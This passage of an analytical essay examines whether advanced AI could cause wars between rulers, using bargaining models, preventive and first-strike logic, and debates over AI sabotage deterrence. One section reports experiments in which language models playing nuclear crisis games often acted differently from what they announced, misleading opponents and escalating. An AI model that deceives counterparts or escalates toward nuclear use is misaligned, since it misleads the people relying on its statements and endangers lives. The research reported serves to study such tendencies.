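Kreps argues that AI could eventually make such wars less likely. In her view, the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states know something powerful is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period gives states more chances to miscalculate, so she thinks a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow and secretive one.

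Kreps sees AGI mainly as a tool for prediction and planning. It could estimate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or warn a leader that sanctions were likely to provoke an attack. Rivals could run separate systems but agree on how to test them and present their results. Even partial agreement about the likely consequences of an action would give their diplomats a common starting point.

In the bargaining example, a forecast would reduce the risk of war only if it were accurate enough. Suppose A's AI can tell whether B is strong with 90% accuracy. A then makes the low offer only when the AI reports that B is weak, and the chance of war falls from 25% to 2.5%. With 80% accuracy, the chance of war would stay at 25%. A report that B is strong would raise the probability that B is strong from 25% to only 57%, which is still below 60%, so A would make the low offer anyway.

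Better forecasts can even cause wars. Suppose there is a 70% chance that B is strong. Without a forecast, A makes the safe offer and there is no war. With a forecast that is 90% accurate, A makes the low offer whenever the AI predicts that B is weak. The AI makes that prediction in 10% of the cases where B is strong, so the chance of war rises from 0 to 7%. A perfect forecast would prevent war in both cases, but a ruler with a cyber weapon to hide would try hard to stop a rival from having such a forecast.

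Rulers can still reach a deal if they share the same uncertainty about who would win. If both put the odds at even, for example, they can divide the prize equally. A deal is harder to reach when one knows something the other doesn't, and private forecasts could widen that gap. This supports Kreps's proposal for common methods, though the rulers would have to agree on those methods before the AI could help them agree on anything else.

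Kreps assumes moderate transparency, with enough published test results and visible computing capacity for governments to follow each other's progress. She admits that a state could be at a disadvantage if it opened up while its rival stayed secretive, but argues that both want to avoid a catastrophic miscalculation and so could move in small, verifiable steps, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. But these steps mostly reveal how much computing a ruler is doing, which is already the easiest part to see, and much less about what the ruler's best systems can do.

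Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, writing in the same collection, expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. On Kreps's reasoning, an earlier arrival would shorten the dangerous period but also leave less time to build the openness her argument requires. Brundage thinks speed is a danger too, because competitors cut corners on safety. The ambiguity might also continue after AGI, since rulers would still be improving their systems and each might wonder how close the others were to superintelligence.

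### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several experiments have had language models play out or advise on a crisis to test how AI systems judge a rival. In the most detailed, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to predict the other's move rather than react to it.

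The models often misled each other. Their actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when little was at stake, but at moderate stakes 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. The models also misjudged each other at critical moments. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had often acted less aggressively than it threatened to. On the last turn, Gemini noted this habit and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear one. In other games, models noticed warning signs and still predicted restraint.

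In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. When one model took a nuclear action, from a threat to a strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and this kind of private information is particularly dangerous. An online critique, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that both of these games ended immediately, so the models had no chance to respond to the accident.

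The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game. A model that turned to nuclear weapons may therefore just have been playing well. Payne also told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, although each model played both roles. He cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding, and newer models have since replaced all three he tested.

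A much larger experiment found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Half of the 151 basic scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis. In these, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%.

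The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. The rest of the difference may come from how the two tests were designed. Payne's models faced an opponent who was trying to beat them, while those in the benchmark answered a single question with no opponent and no score.

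Small changes to the instructions can affect a model's advice as much as the strategic situation does. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on whether to attack an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In a version where the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to reason in English, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs, compared with 37% when the prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of the language.

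*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested communication in a simpler game, in which models repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing. A player did best by attacking a passive opponent, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. War broke out in 65% of two-player games, and in 42.5% when the players could exchange non-binding messages. This does not show that rulers would believe each other's claims about strength, because the players had no hidden strength to lie about and only had to persuade each other that peace was likely to last.

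With three players and no messages, war broke out in 81.3% of Chupilkin's games. The rate may be higher than with two players simply because there is one more player who might start a war. If each player decides independently and is equally likely to attack, a war rate of 65% with two players implies a rate of about 79% with three.

None of these experiments involved a human ruler. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data on language models but little evidence of how people would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Much less has been written about how to accept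 defeat or end a nuclear war early. Games with human players, though still only games, are better evidence about human rulers.

The experiments are more directly relevant to rulers who take advice from language models, because the models' tendencies could then affect real decisions. A rival may find such advice hard to predict. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in 24% of the escalation prompts the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Even a ruler with an exact copy of a rival's AI adviser could not be sure what the original would recommend.

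## Shifts in power and first-strike advantages

Commitment problems can lead two rulers to war even when they know how strong each side is now, agree about how strong each will be later, and would both be worse off fighting. The ruler that expects to be weaker later may start a preventive war while it still has the advantage. A ruler may also attack pre-emptively, to gain the advantage of striking first.

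### Fighting before a decline

Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 to divide tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. A would win with probability pH today but only pL tomorrow. Fighting on either day reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB. War today is therefore worth 2pH − cA to A.

To prevent it, B can give A all of today's prize. B can also promise A part of tomorrow's, but only as much as B would still hand over when tomorrow comes. War tomorrow would be worth 1 − pL − cB to B, so B will let A have at most pL + cB. The best A can expect from peace is 1 + pL + cB, and A attacks today if war is worth more than that:

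2pH − pL > 1 + cA + cB

With pH = 0.8, pL = 0.2 and costs of 0.1 each, the left side is 1.4 and the right side is 1.2, so A attacks. A expects 1.5 from war, and the most that B can credibly offer is 1.3. If a court could enforce their agreements, A could have today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's. A would get 1.6 and B would get 0.4, so both would do better than by fighting today, from which B expects only 0.3. Without a court, B would not settle for 0.4 tomorrow because it could get 0.7 by fighting then, and A knows this.

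Even A's total of 1.3 is optimistic, because it assumes that B will let A have everything that peace saves tomorrow. If B keeps the savings, A gets only 0.1 tomorrow and 1.1 in total.

Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. This can happen even if it does not fear a later attack or think its rival greedy or hostile. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans without any war. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. But he thinks it made them much more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

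### Why patient rulers are hard to buy off

Rulers usually expect to divide more than two prizes. Suppose there is a new prize every year forever, and each ruler values next year's at 99% of this year's. The whole series is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times one year's prize. Suppose also that A has a 50% chance of winning a war fought this year and a 30% chance of winning one fought in any later year.

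War now is worth 50 − cA to A. To keep the peace, B can offer all of this year's prize, worth 1, and from next year on an amount worth up to 30 + cB, which A discounts by 1% because it comes a year later. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.99 × (30 + cB) = 30.7 + 0.99cB to A. A attacks unless the two sides' combined costs of war exceed about 19 times the yearly prize, which is nearly a fifth of the value of all they will ever divide.

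B's difficulty is that it can offer only one year's prize before the balance shifts, and that is 1% of what is at stake. This would be enough for a ruler who valued next year's prize at half of this year's, because the whole series would be worth twice this year's prize and an even chance of winning it would be worth the same as this year's prize. A ruler who valued next year's prize at 99.9% of this year's would attack unless the losses from war were worth about 199 years' prizes. Combined losses of 50 years' prizes would deter the ruler with a factor of 0.99 but not this one.

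When power is shifting, patience makes war more likely, because a patient ruler cares more about the weak position it will be stuck in. In other settings, patience often helps people cooperate, because they have more to lose from a broken relationship. Rulers who expect to die or lose office soon have less reason to care about their future position. Advanced AI might produce rulers who expect medicine to keep them alive for centuries, or whose aims concern the distant future, and a single year's concessions would matter very little to them.

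Growth has a similar effect. In the two-day example, A would never attack if its chance of winning fell from 50% to 30%, since 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 is less than 1. But if tomorrow's prize is 10 instead of 1, war today is worth 5.5 − cA to A, while the best B can offer is 1 + 3 + cB. A now attacks if the total cost of war is below 1.5. Rulers about to divide the galaxy would be an extreme case, because everything they own today would be tiny compared with what they were dividing.

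B could pay more now by borrowing, but there may be no lender if two rulers own nearly everything. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the bargaining model and finds that higher interest rates make preventive war more likely, because they make it more expensive for the rising state to compensate its rival in advance. It also finds that improbable but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. A breakthrough to superintelligence might be such a shift.

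A slower decline gives B more time to compensate A. If A's chance of winning fell from 50% to 30% in equal steps over 20 years, B could give A the whole prize in each of those years. If they split the costs of war equally, A would attack only if the total were less than about 8 years' worth of the prize, compared with 19 years' worth if the fall were sudden. If the decline took 40 years, B could compensate A throughout, and both would prefer peace however small the costs of war. The speed of the shift therefore matters as well as its size, and what counts as fast depends on how much the rising side can hand over during the shift.

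### Powell's condition

Powell gives a general rule that covers these cases. Each side can secure some amount by fighting. The surplus from peace is the total to be divided minus both of those amounts. Bargaining fails if the amount one side can secure by fighting rises by more than this surplus from one period to the next.

In the yearly example with costs of 5 each, each side can secure 45 by fighting now, so peace saves 10. Next year B will be able to secure 65, which is worth about 64.4 today. This increase of 19.4 is nearly twice what peace saves, so A attacks.

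The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. In the 20-year decline, B's position improves by only about half a year's prize at each step. If each side lost 2 by fighting, the surplus would be 4, and no single step would come close. A would attack anyway, because the small steps add up to a loss that B cannot compensate A for. A ruler who checked only next year's balance would not see this cumulative loss.

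Powell also applies the idea to factions inside a state. Suppose two states are equally strong and war destroys 10% of the prize. The faction ruling one of them has a 50% chance of keeping power if it makes a deal and 90% if it wins a war, and whichever faction is out of power gets a tenth of the state's share. That faction would reject any deal that gave its state less than about 74% of the prize, but the other state would concede no more than 55%. Unlike a single secure owner, a company's executives or a general with a new automated army might be in this position, if peace would let their colleagues or the courts take the AI away from them.

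Rulers might also fight without any shift in power, because arming against a rival is expensive and a victor could stop. Suppose two equal sides each spend 10% of the prize on defence every year, which leaves each with 40%. If war would destroy 15% of the prize, an even chance of winning the rest is worth 42.5%, so both would do better by fighting. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best moment, even though he seems to have believed that deterrence would work. Automated defence might be cheaper than an army of conscripts, but it could absorb most of what the rulers produced if each had to match every improvement in the other's AI.

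It is hard to establish how often shifts in power have caused wars. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a proper test must measure how leaders expected the balance of power to change, not just how it did change. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls the mechanism's importance an open question. He notes that the shift it requires looks suspiciously large, and that the best statistical evidence comes from American state politics, where parties about to lose a legislature try to lock in their policies. That evidence tells us little about rulers with armies. Still, he gives a reason to take sudden shifts seriously when there are more than two sides, since a third side can change the balance between the others just by switching its support. Five factions would have many opportunities to do this.

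### Giving up power to keep the peace

The derivations so far take the shift in power as given. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why the rising side does not give up some of its future strength to avoid being attacked. In his model, two sides who know everything about each other never fight if they can bargain over the sources of their power as well as the prize, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise be.

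In the two-day example, B wants to prevent an attack by A, whose chance of winning will fall from 80% to 20%. B could scrap enough weapons to keep A's chance at 40% or more. A could then expect all of today's prize and at least 0.5 tomorrow, which matches the 1.5 it expects from war. B would get up to 0.5, compared with 0.3 from war. B's promise to give A that share tomorrow is credible because B would no longer be strong enough to break it.

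Chadefaux finds many cases in which states have done something like this. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the fleet at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States gave up much of a building programme that would have overtaken the Royal Navy. The European Coal and Steel Community put French and German production under a joint authority in the 1950s, so that Germany could grow without France fearing what it would build. But when Russian victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the powers restored the balance in 1772 by taking territory from Poland. Rulers with advanced AI might also keep the peace among themselves at the expense of somebody weaker.

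The equivalent for AI would be dismantling data centres, sharing a model or pausing development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interests under certain conditions, so a rising state might slow down without being forced to. But Chadefaux also describes several ways bargaining over power can fail, and most of them seem to be bigger problems for AI than for battleships.

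One is that power may come in large, indivisible amounts. In the yearly example, with even odds now and costs of 5 each, neither side attacks as long as A's future chance of winning stays between about 40% and 60%. Suppose B has a breakthrough that it can either keep or hand over. If B keeps it, A's chance will fall to 30%, so A attacks. If B agrees to hand it over, A's chance will rise to 70%, so B becomes the declining side and has the same reason to attack. Chadefaux gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example of such a large shift, and superintelligence might be another.

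Knowledge is also hard to give up, because researchers cannot forget an algorithm the way a navy can scrap a ship. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill and knowledge are little use in war without material strength. This is a fair reply as long as AI needs vast numbers of chips, which a ruler can destroy in front of witnesses. It would be much weaker if better algorithms let a few hidden machines do the same work.

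Another difficulty is that the sources of power may also be sources of wealth. China might refuse to slow its whole economy to reassure its neighbours, and a ruler who uses the same data centres to design medicines and missiles would face the same choice. Chadefaux shows that war can then occur if one side is more patient than the other. The most dangerous pair is a patient declining ruler and an impatient rising one, because the rising ruler will not sacrifice much now for peace later.

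Such bargains are also harder with more rulers. A faction that disarms to satisfy one neighbour becomes weaker against the others, and may prefer to fight that neighbour instead. Finally, concessions can endanger the leader who makes them. In 1930 an assassin tried to kill Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he agreed to a naval treaty that nationalists saw as a betrayal. A ruler with an automated army has less to fear from angry officers, but his promise not to rearm might not outlive him if his successor has different aims.

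### Shifts that a ruler chooses or only suspects

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, not from economic growth. A ruler who expects to be attacked for arming can therefore decide not to. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, gives the example of Iran, which was not catching up with the United States economically but could have transformed its position by building a nuclear weapon. A nuclear programme can take many years to produce a weapon, and until then it invites attack without offering protection.

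Debs and Monteiro show that rivals stay at peace if they can see each other's programmes perfectly. Otherwise, a ruler may hope to finish a weapon before the others find out, and the others may attack on suspicion alone.

Even a slight suspicion that a rival has a secret programme may be enough to justify attacking. In the yearly example, A and B are now equal and each would lose 5 by fighting. If B has no secret programme, peace is worth 50 to A. If B has one, A's chance of winning will fall to 30% next year, and peace is worth only about 30, assuming that they share what they save by not fighting. War now is worth 45, so A should attack if it thinks the chance that B has a programme is above about 25%. At a suspicion of 26%, nearly three out of four such attacks would be on a rival that had no programme. If each side would lose only 1 by fighting, a suspicion of just over 5% would be enough.

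AI development fits the dangerous conditions in this account fairly well. Much of it is hard to observe, and the time between a decision and its results might be short. A nuclear programme takes years, so opponents have time to find it and threaten to bomb it. If an AI project improved itself in a few weeks, it might be finished before opponents had time to decide on a threat.

A possible shift in power gives a ruler less reason to attack than a certain one, if both sides know the odds. With costs of 5 each, A would attack to prevent a fall to 30% only if it thought the fall more than about 53% likely. If a breakthrough would leave A helpless, a chance of about 19% would be enough. These figures assume that the danger passes if the breakthrough does not come next year. If the danger returned every year, A would have more reason to attack.

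Rulers may also be unsure whether their aims conflict. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that responds to this doubt with limited containment, such as arming a little or restricting trade. This reduces what a hostile rising state could gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In the model, this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the shift in power is large. The declining state launches a preventive attack only when it knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. This is encouraging for rulers who want modest and different things, but not much help if both want as much of the universe as they can get.

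### The advantage of striking first

Two equal rivals whose power is not changing at all may still be unable to keep the peace if whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and ps its chance if B does. A will leave a division alone only if its share is at least pf − cA. B will do so only if A's share is no more than ps + cB. No division satisfies both if

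pf − ps > cA + cB

The left side is how much A's chance of winning improves if it strikes first instead of being struck. Suppose A wins 75% of the time when it attacks first and 35% when B does, and war costs each side 0.1. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.65. B wins 65% of the time when it attacks first, so it will attack unless it gets at least 0.55. These shares add up to 1.2, but there is only 1 to divide, so no division is stable. The first-strike advantage of 0.4 is twice the total cost of 0.2.

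This is so even though both would prefer a deal to war. If they attacked at the same time with even chances of winning, war would be worth 0.4 to each, while an equal split would give each 0.5. Either could do better still by agreeing to the split and then attacking. Powell treats this as another shift in power, as do Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007). A ruler who talks instead of attacking gives the rival a chance to gain the advantage of striking first.

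Fearon distinguishes a first-strike advantage from two other things people mean by an offensive advantage. If attacking is merely cheaper than defending, the range of acceptable deals narrows but does not vanish. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and total victory or defeat more likely, rulers who care mainly about survival may become more cautious. A cyberweapon that is cheap to use is therefore less of a threat to peace than one that disables the rival's forces before they can respond.

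Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused war by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages are more likely to make other problems worse. If A's chance of winning were 60% when it attacked first and 50% when B did, with costs of 0.1 each, the stable range would run only from 0.5 to 0.6, which leaves little room for error. But the 1914 example is reassuring only about familiar weapons, and rulers with advanced AI might acquire a first-strike advantage that nobody had lived with before.

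Two rulers could try to remove the first-strike advantage. Chadefaux mentions demilitarised zones, troop withdrawals from borders and Gorbachev's decision in 1988 to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men, which made a surprise attack in Europe almost impossible. Pre-emptive wars are rare, and Chadefaux suggests this may be because states defuse such situations before they become acute. It is less obvious what the rulers should withdraw if their weapons are programs that can be sent across the world in a second.

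### A contest that the first attacker wins

Some people fear that AI will create an extreme first-strike advantage even if every system obeys its owner. They expect the first owners of human-level AI to be unable or unwilling to stop others from building it, since sabotage might fail or lead to nuclear war. More and more people would then own AI that could improve itself. Sooner or later one of them would tell it to hide, build factories underground or in space, and keep improving until it had a weapon that nobody could stop. Everyone would know that the others could do this, and the first to act would win. The owners would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, and they would play it only once.

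If the first attack wins, the first owner of such an AI should have been able to win before rivals caught up. If that was too difficult, it is not clear why a later owner would find it easy. The best answer is that early systems might be too weak and later ones strong enough, or that the first owner might not dare to attack. Destroying rivals is also easier than policing the whole world to prevent new ones. But survivors could then rebuild, so the attack might not end the contest.

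The plan also depends on secrecy. Factories need energy and materials and give off heat, and rivals with advanced AI would be looking for them. A hidden project starts small. If it began with 1% of its rivals' capacity and doubled every six months while they doubled every year, it would need between six and seven years to catch up. If it grew no faster than they did, it would never catch up. A hidden project is therefore most dangerous when its rivals are holding back, for instance because they have agreed to a pause. Secrecy might matter less if a small advantage in intelligence could produce a weapon that needed little industry, such as an engineered pathogen.

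Speed matters because the attacker has to finish before anyone can respond. A lead of a few months matters little if weapons change slowly, but it could matter a great deal if AI compresses decades of military research into those months. Whether any ruler would gain a large enough lead in AI is a separate question from what rulers would do with one.

Much then depends on whether the victims can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the condition for a first strike between nuclear powers. If π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal, V the value of success and D the damage from retaliation, then attacking is worthwhile only if πV is more than (1 − π)D, leaving aside the cost of the strike itself. The attacker must be more than 99% sure of success if the damage from retaliation would be 100 times the value of success, but a 10% chance is enough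 if success is worth ten times the damage. A ruler who wants whole galaxies, and has a bunker and spare factories, might value success that highly relative to the damage.

The same paper argues that a race to build artificial general intelligence has no equivalent of a second strike, because a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe. That claim is about who deploys AI first. A state that lost the race could still retaliate with its nuclear-armed submarines until the winner found a way to disable them all.

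The rulers may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose five rulers each hold a fifth of everything, and an attacker wins everything if it succeeds but loses its own share if it fails. A ruler with linear values gains by attacking if the chance of success is above 20%. A ruler who values a share at its square root needs a chance of about 45%. If all five valued shares that way and attacks were unlikely to succeed, none would want to start a war. Fear could still lead them to attack, because it lowers the chance of success they need. If each thought there was a 30% chance that another ruler would attack successfully, a fifth of everything would be worth only 0.14 to a ruler with linear values, who would then gain by attacking with a 15% chance of success.

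Adding rulers could make war more or less likely. More people might attack, and each has a smaller share to lose. If each of ten rulers had a 1% chance of attacking each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attack would be about 10% a year. With a hundred rulers, it would be about 63%. But an attacker must also disarm more rivals. If the chance of disarming any one rival is 90%, the chance of disarming four at once is about 66%. If it is 60%, the chance of disarming four is only 13%. At 60%, a ruler with linear values would attack a single equal rival, because a 60% chance of taking everything is worth more than the half they already have, but would leave four equal rivals alone, because a 13% chance is worth less than their fifth. As with AI revolts, a flaw that all four shared would remove this protection.

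## Would a lead in AI provoke a preventive attack?

The chances of disarming a rival in these examples are invented, and real rulers would not know the true chances. A government that feared a rival's AI would have to guess how much power it would bring, how soon it would arrive and whether an attack could stop it. Most of the literature on this question is about two states. China might attack American data centres to prevent the United States from building superintelligence, or the United States might build it first and attack China to keep it from catching up.

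### The prediction that rivals will sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, because the rival could dominate them if it succeeded and endanger them if it lost control of its AI. The sabotage might begin with covert operations to spoil a model's training and escalate to destroying data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang not only expect the threat of sabotage to stop great powers from racing ahead but also recommend advancing slowly under that threat, which they think is the safest course.

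The prediction that a lead in AI would provoke a preventive attack depends on how much a country would lose if its rival had superintelligence first. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of AI deterrence, emphasizes the speed of weapons development more than any single superweapon. A state with vastly better AI could develop and deploy new weapons faster than its rivals, and might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence. For example, American promises to use such an AI peacefully would not reassure Russia.

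Delaney's earlier essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, put the chance of a decisive strategic advantage above 50% because a country with sole superintelligence could outgrow the rest of the world, invent new weapons or disable its rivals' nuclear forces. A reader who had studied the same question put the chance below 10%, because almost none of the capabilities people imagine would reliably overcome nuclear retaliation. In the earlier example of two equal rulers who divide a new prize every year, a ruler would attack if it saw more than about a 19% chance that a rival's breakthrough would leave it helpless. By that threshold, if superintelligence were about to arrive, a government would attack if it shared Delaney's estimate but not if it shared the reader's.

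Delaney later divided the prediction into three claims. He gives a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. China has capable spies, and the transition would probably take months or years, which would give the spies time to notice. But many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

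If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will use sabotage or force to delay American AI by at least six months. Its options include cyberattacks, hiring criminals to cut cables, assassinations, missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the United States. China might hold back if it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by stealing American models. The United States apparently could not tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so it might mistake a conventional strike on data centres for the start of a nuclear war.

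Finally, Delaney sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25% for the whole prediction. The same figures give a 42% chance that China attacks effectively (0.7 × 0.6) and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The 17% is not the chance of war, since China might use only cyberattacks and the United States might just move its work into underground data centres. All these percentages rest on one researcher's judgement. Someone who thinks a decisive advantage unlikely would probably lower the first figure, and therefore every figure that depends on it. But the first figure is for a claim about what China believes, which could be true even if superintelligence would bring no such advantage.

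### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed state. In his view, the most important feature of nuclear weapons is that they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and has still failed to make North Korea give up its weapons. Even if AI made one country far richer than its rivals, that wealth alone would not let it invade the nuclear-armed ones.

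To escape retaliation, an attacker would need to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. To destroy them, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If there were 100 separate targets and the attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have only about a 37% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9% per target, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one survived.

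The defender would also respond. Fearon suggests decoys, command systems disconnected from outside networks, and printed tables of random codes. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai. A perfect missile shield might not help the attacker much, because people who can smuggle tonnes of drugs across a border could smuggle a small nuclear bomb. No amount of intelligence can predict everything. If a general picks a route of attack by tossing a coin in private, an enemy's AI cannot know the result before the order goes out.

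The weak point in this argument is that one flaw in a command network could disable many weapons at once, and adding launchers would then give little protection. Fearon replies that a cyberattack on command systems would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. He also expects defenders to isolate their systems more carefully as the danger grows. But isolating systems takes time, and a state with a long lead in superintelligence might discover flaws faster than its rival could repair them.

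Still, the attacker would have to risk its cities on an operation nobody had ever tried. Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds, because it would have no real cases to learn from. His argument is therefore stronger as a reason not to attempt a disarming strike than as proof that one would fail. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he suspects the country would then have more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

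Fearon guesses that in wars that stay below the nuclear level, AI would favour the defender once both sides had it. Better surveillance and targeting hurt attackers who have to cross open ground more than they hurt defenders. Both sides would also be less confident in any complicated operation if each might have penetrated the other's computers. But an AI that could fix all the flaws in its owner's computers while disabling the enemy's communications could make a conventional attack much easier for a time. This matters for a place like Taiwan, where either side might hope to win quickly without threatening the other's survival.

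A secure nuclear force protects a country's own territory better than it protects its claim to anything else. North Korea is safe from invasion but has little say in how the rest of the world is run. If the United States used superintelligence to claim most of the solar system, China might survive untouched and still lose nearly everything that a ruler with linear values cares about. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. China could bid for a share of space this way only if its rulers cared enough about space to endanger their cities. Factions without nuclear weapons could not make such a bid.

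Leaders might also attack because they wrongly believed that a rival was about to become safe from retaliation. Mueller and Brundage both raise this danger in the same collection. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely even if AI makes one more likely to succeed. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike, and about the arms race that would follow if AI weakened a country's ability to retaliate. His argument may therefore help most to prevent war if leaders themselves accept it.

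### Whether threats of sabotage would keep the peace

Even if China expected the worst from American superintelligence, it might not be able to stop the US from building it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, criticised the sabotage proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. If one country reached superintelligence before the other attacked, it might also be able to block the attack.

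Mazarr thinks the worst problem is that threats of sabotage would make both sides nervous. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to hurry. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so waiting is dangerous. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and could easily mistake an ordinary advance for the decisive one.

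Delaney's partial reply is that a threat can deter without a clear threshold. Russia does not know exactly which incursion by its aircraft would lead a NATO country to shoot, but it is probably more cautious than it would be if NATO never shot. China could also begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate. It might not need to hit hundreds of sites, since the most advanced computing is concentrated in relatively few places. This makes a limited campaign of sabotage more plausible, but mistakes would still be a danger, and a slow campaign would give the United States time to disperse its computers or retaliate.

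Mazarr's deeper disagreement is about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps, with AI far ahead of humans in some fields and less useful in others, and years of delay before discoveries become products and weapons. No country would then have a single moment when it could dominate the rest. He finds that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, while American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there. If he is right, the balance of power would shift slowly enough for the two sides to adjust, as in the earlier example of a 40-year decline. He allows that this could change if there were one clear threshold on the way to superintelligence.

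His alternative is for both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make such attacks harder. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could survive a dangerous transition whether or not it won the race. Delaney suggests that someone who welcomed sabotage as a way to slow AI should instead favour remote data centres, which a rival could destroy with less loss of life, and cybersecurity weak enough for rivals to see what was happening.

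Stronger protection should reduce the danger of attack once it is in place. Until then, the danger could increase, because a rival that sees the leader moving its computers underground may conclude that it has to attack soon or lose the chance.

### Who would attack, and when

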